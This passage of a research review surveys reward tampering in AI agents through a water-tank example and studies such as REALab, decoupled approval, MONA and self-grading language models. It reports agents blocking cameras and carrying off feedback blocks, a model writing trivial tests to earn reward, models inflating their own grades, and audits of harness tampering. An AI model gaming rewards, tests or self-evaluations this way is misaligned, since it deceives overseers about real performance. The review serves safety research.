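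A reward over a short period, such as the next hour, might reduce the danger, but Byrnes objects that it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes still thinks a solution probably exists, because many people do care about others for their own sake. The brain's reward system may respond to what people are thinking as well as to what happens to them. In the tank example, a reward that also responds to the agent's thoughts could discourage a plan to use COVER before the agent tried it, but nobody yet knows how to write such a reward.

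Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has since put the idea into practice. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Byrnes attributes much of the good behaviour of current language models to the human writing they imitate, and agents trained without human data would not inherit that behaviour. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects failures like the paint shaker to become a serious problem again in such systems, because programmers have to write the reward functions in code and can't describe what they want in ordinary language.

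### Reward as evidence about a goal

A proposal from 2026 separates the reward signal from the goal. In standard reinforcement learning, according to slides by de Font Reaulx, the agent both learns from reward and aims at it. In the proposal, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines what is valuable, and rewards are only observations that help the agent estimate $\theta$. Other information can also change what the agent wants, just as someone may want a donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

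This changes what the agent learns from COVER. Let $\theta_1$ mean that the goal is water and $\theta_2$ that the goal is the report "full", and suppose the agent knows that the camera produces its reward. Whichever goal is right, it expects a reward of 1 after COVER:

$$P(r=1 \mid \text{COVER}, \theta_1) = P(r=1 \mid \text{COVER}, \theta_2) = 1$$

The reward therefore doesn't change this agent's beliefs about the goal. Cohen's agent reached a different conclusion because its distal model included an assumption about where the reward signal comes from, and the card showed that assumption was false. The agent here treats the source of the reward signal and what is valuable as separate questions.

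Suppose the agent gives $\theta_2$ a probability of $q$. FILL is worth 0.9 under either hypothesis, and COVER is worth $q$, so the agent fills the tank as long as $q$ is below 0.9. Trying COVER doesn't raise $q$. Filling the tank doesn't lower it, because real water earns the same reward from the camera under both hypotheses. The rewards alone can't teach this agent to value water over the report, so its preference has to come from its initial beliefs or from another kind of evidence, such as people's judgements of the hypotheses.

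## What experiments with trained agents show

Arguments about what an agent will come to value rest on assumptions about training, and experiments can check some of those assumptions. Researchers have worked out what an agent must know about the world to do many tasks well. They have also trained similar agents on different scores and counted how often each one tampers.

### What a competent agent has to know

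*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned what its actions do. It also shows how to recover this knowledge by giving the agent goals and watching which action it takes first.

Suppose a tester wants to know how likely the agent thinks FILL is to work. The tester gives the agent a goal it can meet either by starting with WIPE and having more than $k$ of the next 20 attempts to fill an empty tank work, or by starting with LOOK and having $k$ or fewer work. A good agent picks WIPE when $k$ is small and LOOK when $k$ is large. If FILL works nine times in ten, the agent should switch to LOOK at $k = 18$, which gives the tester an estimate of $18/20 = 0.9$.

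The theorem covers agents whose chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, on all goals with up to $n$ stages. If an action has a given effect with probability $p$, the tester's estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For FILL, an agent that is perfect on goals with 101 stages reveals $p$ to within about 0.04. An agent that succeeds only half as often as is possible reveals $p$ to within 0.06. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the average error shrank at the rate the theorem predicts, even though every agent failed some goals completely. Agents that optimize only for the next state are an exception, because their choices need not reveal anything about the world.

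The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so it doesn't apply to water the agent sees only through a camera. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption. The new theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to real states. An agent that never sees the tank still has to know how often FILL works to choose the right first action. Cifuentes notes that the agent may then achieve its goal without ever finding out that it did.

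But if the goals refer to observations, an optimal agent need not know the world behind them. The theorem therefore guarantees that an agent good at many goals about water knows how its actions affect water, but it doesn't guarantee this for an agent that is good only at getting reports. Both theorems also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. GLUE and SIMULATE are permanent, so neither theorem covers a world that contains them. These agents pursue whatever goal they are given, so the theorems show what the agents must know but not what they prefer.

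An agent can also register a corrupted record without acting on it. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) alters a language model's answer while the model is still writing it. All 19 models assigned the text a lower probability after the change, but almost none reported that anyone had interfered. Those that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Altering a model's answer is only loosely comparable to tampering with a camera, and a model can find a word improbable without recognizing that somebody planted it.

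### Feedback that an agent can carry away

In most simulations, reward reaches the agent through a channel that it can't touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which all feedback passes through objects that the agent can push. A typical one is a pair of blocks that store a number as the distance between them. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every reading after that.

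In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. An agent trained on reward readings ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. An agent trained to imitate demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone.

The platform measures tampering as the difference between the number the feedback program wrote and the number the agent read. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that tampers from one that fails to keep the mechanism working. An agent could bump into a block by accident, so its tampering rate means little without a comparison.

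### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to compare scores. Some of the agents learned from *approval*, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term effects, and tried only to maximise the approval of their next action. In *decoupled approval*, the agent picks two actions independently, using the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to judge the other, and learns only from that judgement.

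Suppose the supervisor gives FILL 1 point and COVER 0, but carrying out COVER adds 5 to whatever feedback arrives. An agent that asks about the action it takes gets 5 for COVER and 1 for FILL, so it learns to use COVER. Now suppose it asks about a separately chosen action and carries out COVER half the time. This raises every answer by 2.5 on average, to 3.5 for FILL and 2.5 for COVER, so FILL still scores higher.

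The general argument needs one line. Let $\delta(k)$ be the true approval of the action $k$ that the agent asks about, $c$ the corruption, and $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ the change to the agent that makes $k$ more likely. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

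The corruption can be split off this way because it doesn't depend on $k$. The last factor is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so the corruption has no effect on average.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average real reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward readings | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward readings, minus a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
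| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a channel it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a fair estimate of accidental tampering. The better version of decoupled approval matched that rate. Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval, which cut the rate from 78 to 18 per cent with policy gradients, and the rest came from decoupling. Replacing reward with approval also stopped the agents from planning ahead, so either change could have contributed to that drop.

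These results are good, but the conditions were favourable because the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, which made the supervisor nearly ideal. The argument also fails for an action that raises only its own rating. If COVER's bonus of 5 applied only to questions about COVER, those questions would bring $5p$ on average, where $p$ is how often the agent carries out COVER. COVER would overtake FILL once $p$ exceeded 0.2.

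### Approval that looks ahead

*MONA* applies a similar idea to longer plans. In its camera grid, an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent that plans far ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. An agent that maximises only its next reward, plus approval from an overseer who favours the intended route, pushes in one box.

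*MONA* also varied how far ahead the agent planned. When the approval was noisy, agents with very short horizons failed the task, those with medium horizons did it properly, and those with long horizons blocked the camera. With more noise, the agent had to plan further ahead to succeed, but some horizon still gave good results without tampering.

In a second experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them, regardless of how much the tests covered. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Under *MONA*, the same rewards applied, but passing the tests could not reinforce the way the model had written them. The model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it had never seen.

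The benefit depended on how the overseer formed its judgement. In another task, the overseer determined its approval by letting a frozen model finish the episode and scoring the result, and the agent learned to exploit that score. This is evidence against the rewards based on measured outcomes that Silver and Sutton recommend, at least when the agent can influence the measurement.

Tampering with tests may matter more for agents that rewrite the software they run on. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit the tampering, so one corrupted check can affect every round that follows. It therefore audits the code changes between rounds instead of looking for cheating on single tasks.

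### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade set the reward.

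The effect was largest for writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. When Llama's grade of its own work set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while measured quality stayed at about 0.05. Under outside grading, quality was about 0.20. The average gap between Llama's grade and measured quality was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward. For judging whether film reviews were positive, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade set the reward. Mistral still did its arithmetic task while inflating its grades, getting 75 per cent of the answers right.

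Part of the 0.55 gap may reflect a mismatch between two scales rather than overconfidence. The outside measure, ROUGE, counts how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. That mismatch can't explain why the gap grew when the grade began to determine the reward.

The experiment shows that changing what is scored changes how much models inflate their grades. It doesn't show whether the models could tell that the grades were wrong, because Africa and Ting did not ask them. A researcher could test this by showing each model its own summaries in a fresh conversation, with no reward at stake, and asking for a grade and for what the people training it had wanted. Low grades would suggest that the model could tell its earlier grades were wrong but had been trained to ignore this, while high grades would suggest that its judgement had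 changed too.

### Tampering without a motive

An agent may tamper even when its score gives it no good reason to neglect the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need $h_i$ starts at 0.5 and grows slowly. The agent's total drive, $D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$, starts at 0.75, and the agent earns reward whenever $D$ falls. It also earns a reward for the real task of finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. An extra action resets all three needs to zero, which is a form of input tampering.

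The total reward for satisfying needs has a ceiling, since the gains and losses at each step cancel:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

An agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75, however often it presses reset. Metoyer found that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on each of 200 layouts by pressing reset once or twice and then finishing the task. But only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task with the reset action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

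The agents with the reset action behaved close to randomly and did not overuse reset. In one setting they pressed it on 6 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for random choice. A likely reason for the near-random behaviour is that once the needs are at zero, picking up the key no longer reduces any need, so the agent loses a hint about what to do. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs at all learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 for agents with the reset action.

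Penalizing the agent for each press of the reset button solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs learned the task. All 20 did with a penalty of 0.1, although agents in seven of those runs still pressed reset at least once per episode on average. A designer can penalize presses of a labelled button, but penalizing tampering is much harder when it consists of ordinary movements.

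*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports the same pattern for reward rules found by a search algorithm. All 20 runs learned the task when there was no reset action, and 4 of 20 learned it when there was one. The agents pressed reset less often than they would have by chance. A count of tampering actions is therefore poor evidence of what an agent prefers, because it can be high either when the agent prefers the sensor reading or when it never learned to do anything else.

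### Judging new experience by old values

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) comes closest to testing an agent that protects its current values. When a reward differs greatly from what the agent predicted, the agent briefly trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using its current estimate of value, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

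One of their four small grids contains tomatoes that need watering and a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. Like the taped diamonds in Everitt and colleagues' grid, the bucket changes only what the agent sees. Ordinary agents learned to use the bucket. Agents with the check did about as well as agents trained on the true number of watered tomatoes. The method gave similar results in the other grids and in three simulated robot tasks.

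In the tomato grid, however, Opryshko and colleagues supplied the model that the agent used to score its two copies, and that model didn't count tomatoes as watered when the bucket only made them look watered. The agent also began with experience from a version of the grid without a bucket, where tomatoes looked watered exactly when they were. The result supports the idea that early values can protect an agent from a fake if somebody gives it the means to recognise one, but it doesn't show that an agent would learn to do so unaided.

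Their guarantee depends on the same condition. If the agent's estimate of a policy's value is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the check rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$. If the agent's model counts a fake as success, $\varepsilon$ is large, and the guarantee no longer rules out large drops in true performance.

### What nobody has trained

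No published experiment appears to have trained an agent directly on an action-grounded value and measured how often it tampers. Baisero and Amato came closest when they computed policies for rewards that depend on predictions, but they started from known models, and their problems weren't about tampering.

A first test would be fairly easy in simulation, because a program can copy a simulated world. After each action, the program could run an experiment on the copy, give the agent the result as its reward, and continue from the original. In the tank example, three agents could each be rewarded using a different one of the three experiments scored earlier. If SIMULATE is unavailable and training works, only the agent with the four-step experiment, which drains the tank, should choose FILL over every fake. Metoyer's results suggest that training may not find the behaviour that a score favours.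 Outside a simulation, nobody can copy the world, so the agent would have to learn from occasional real experiments, which may empty the tank.

These studies also do not test Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's prediction that a capable agent would investigate where its reward comes from. The agents in the grids found their shortcuts by trial and error, and the self-grading models had the shortcut built into their task.

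It is also unclear whether an agent would keep track of the water after permanently faking the camera's reading. A researcher could let an agent fill some tanks and leave others empty, have it use GLUE on all of them, and then try to tell from its internal state which tanks held water. The camera would show every tank as full, so any success would have to come from the agent's memory.
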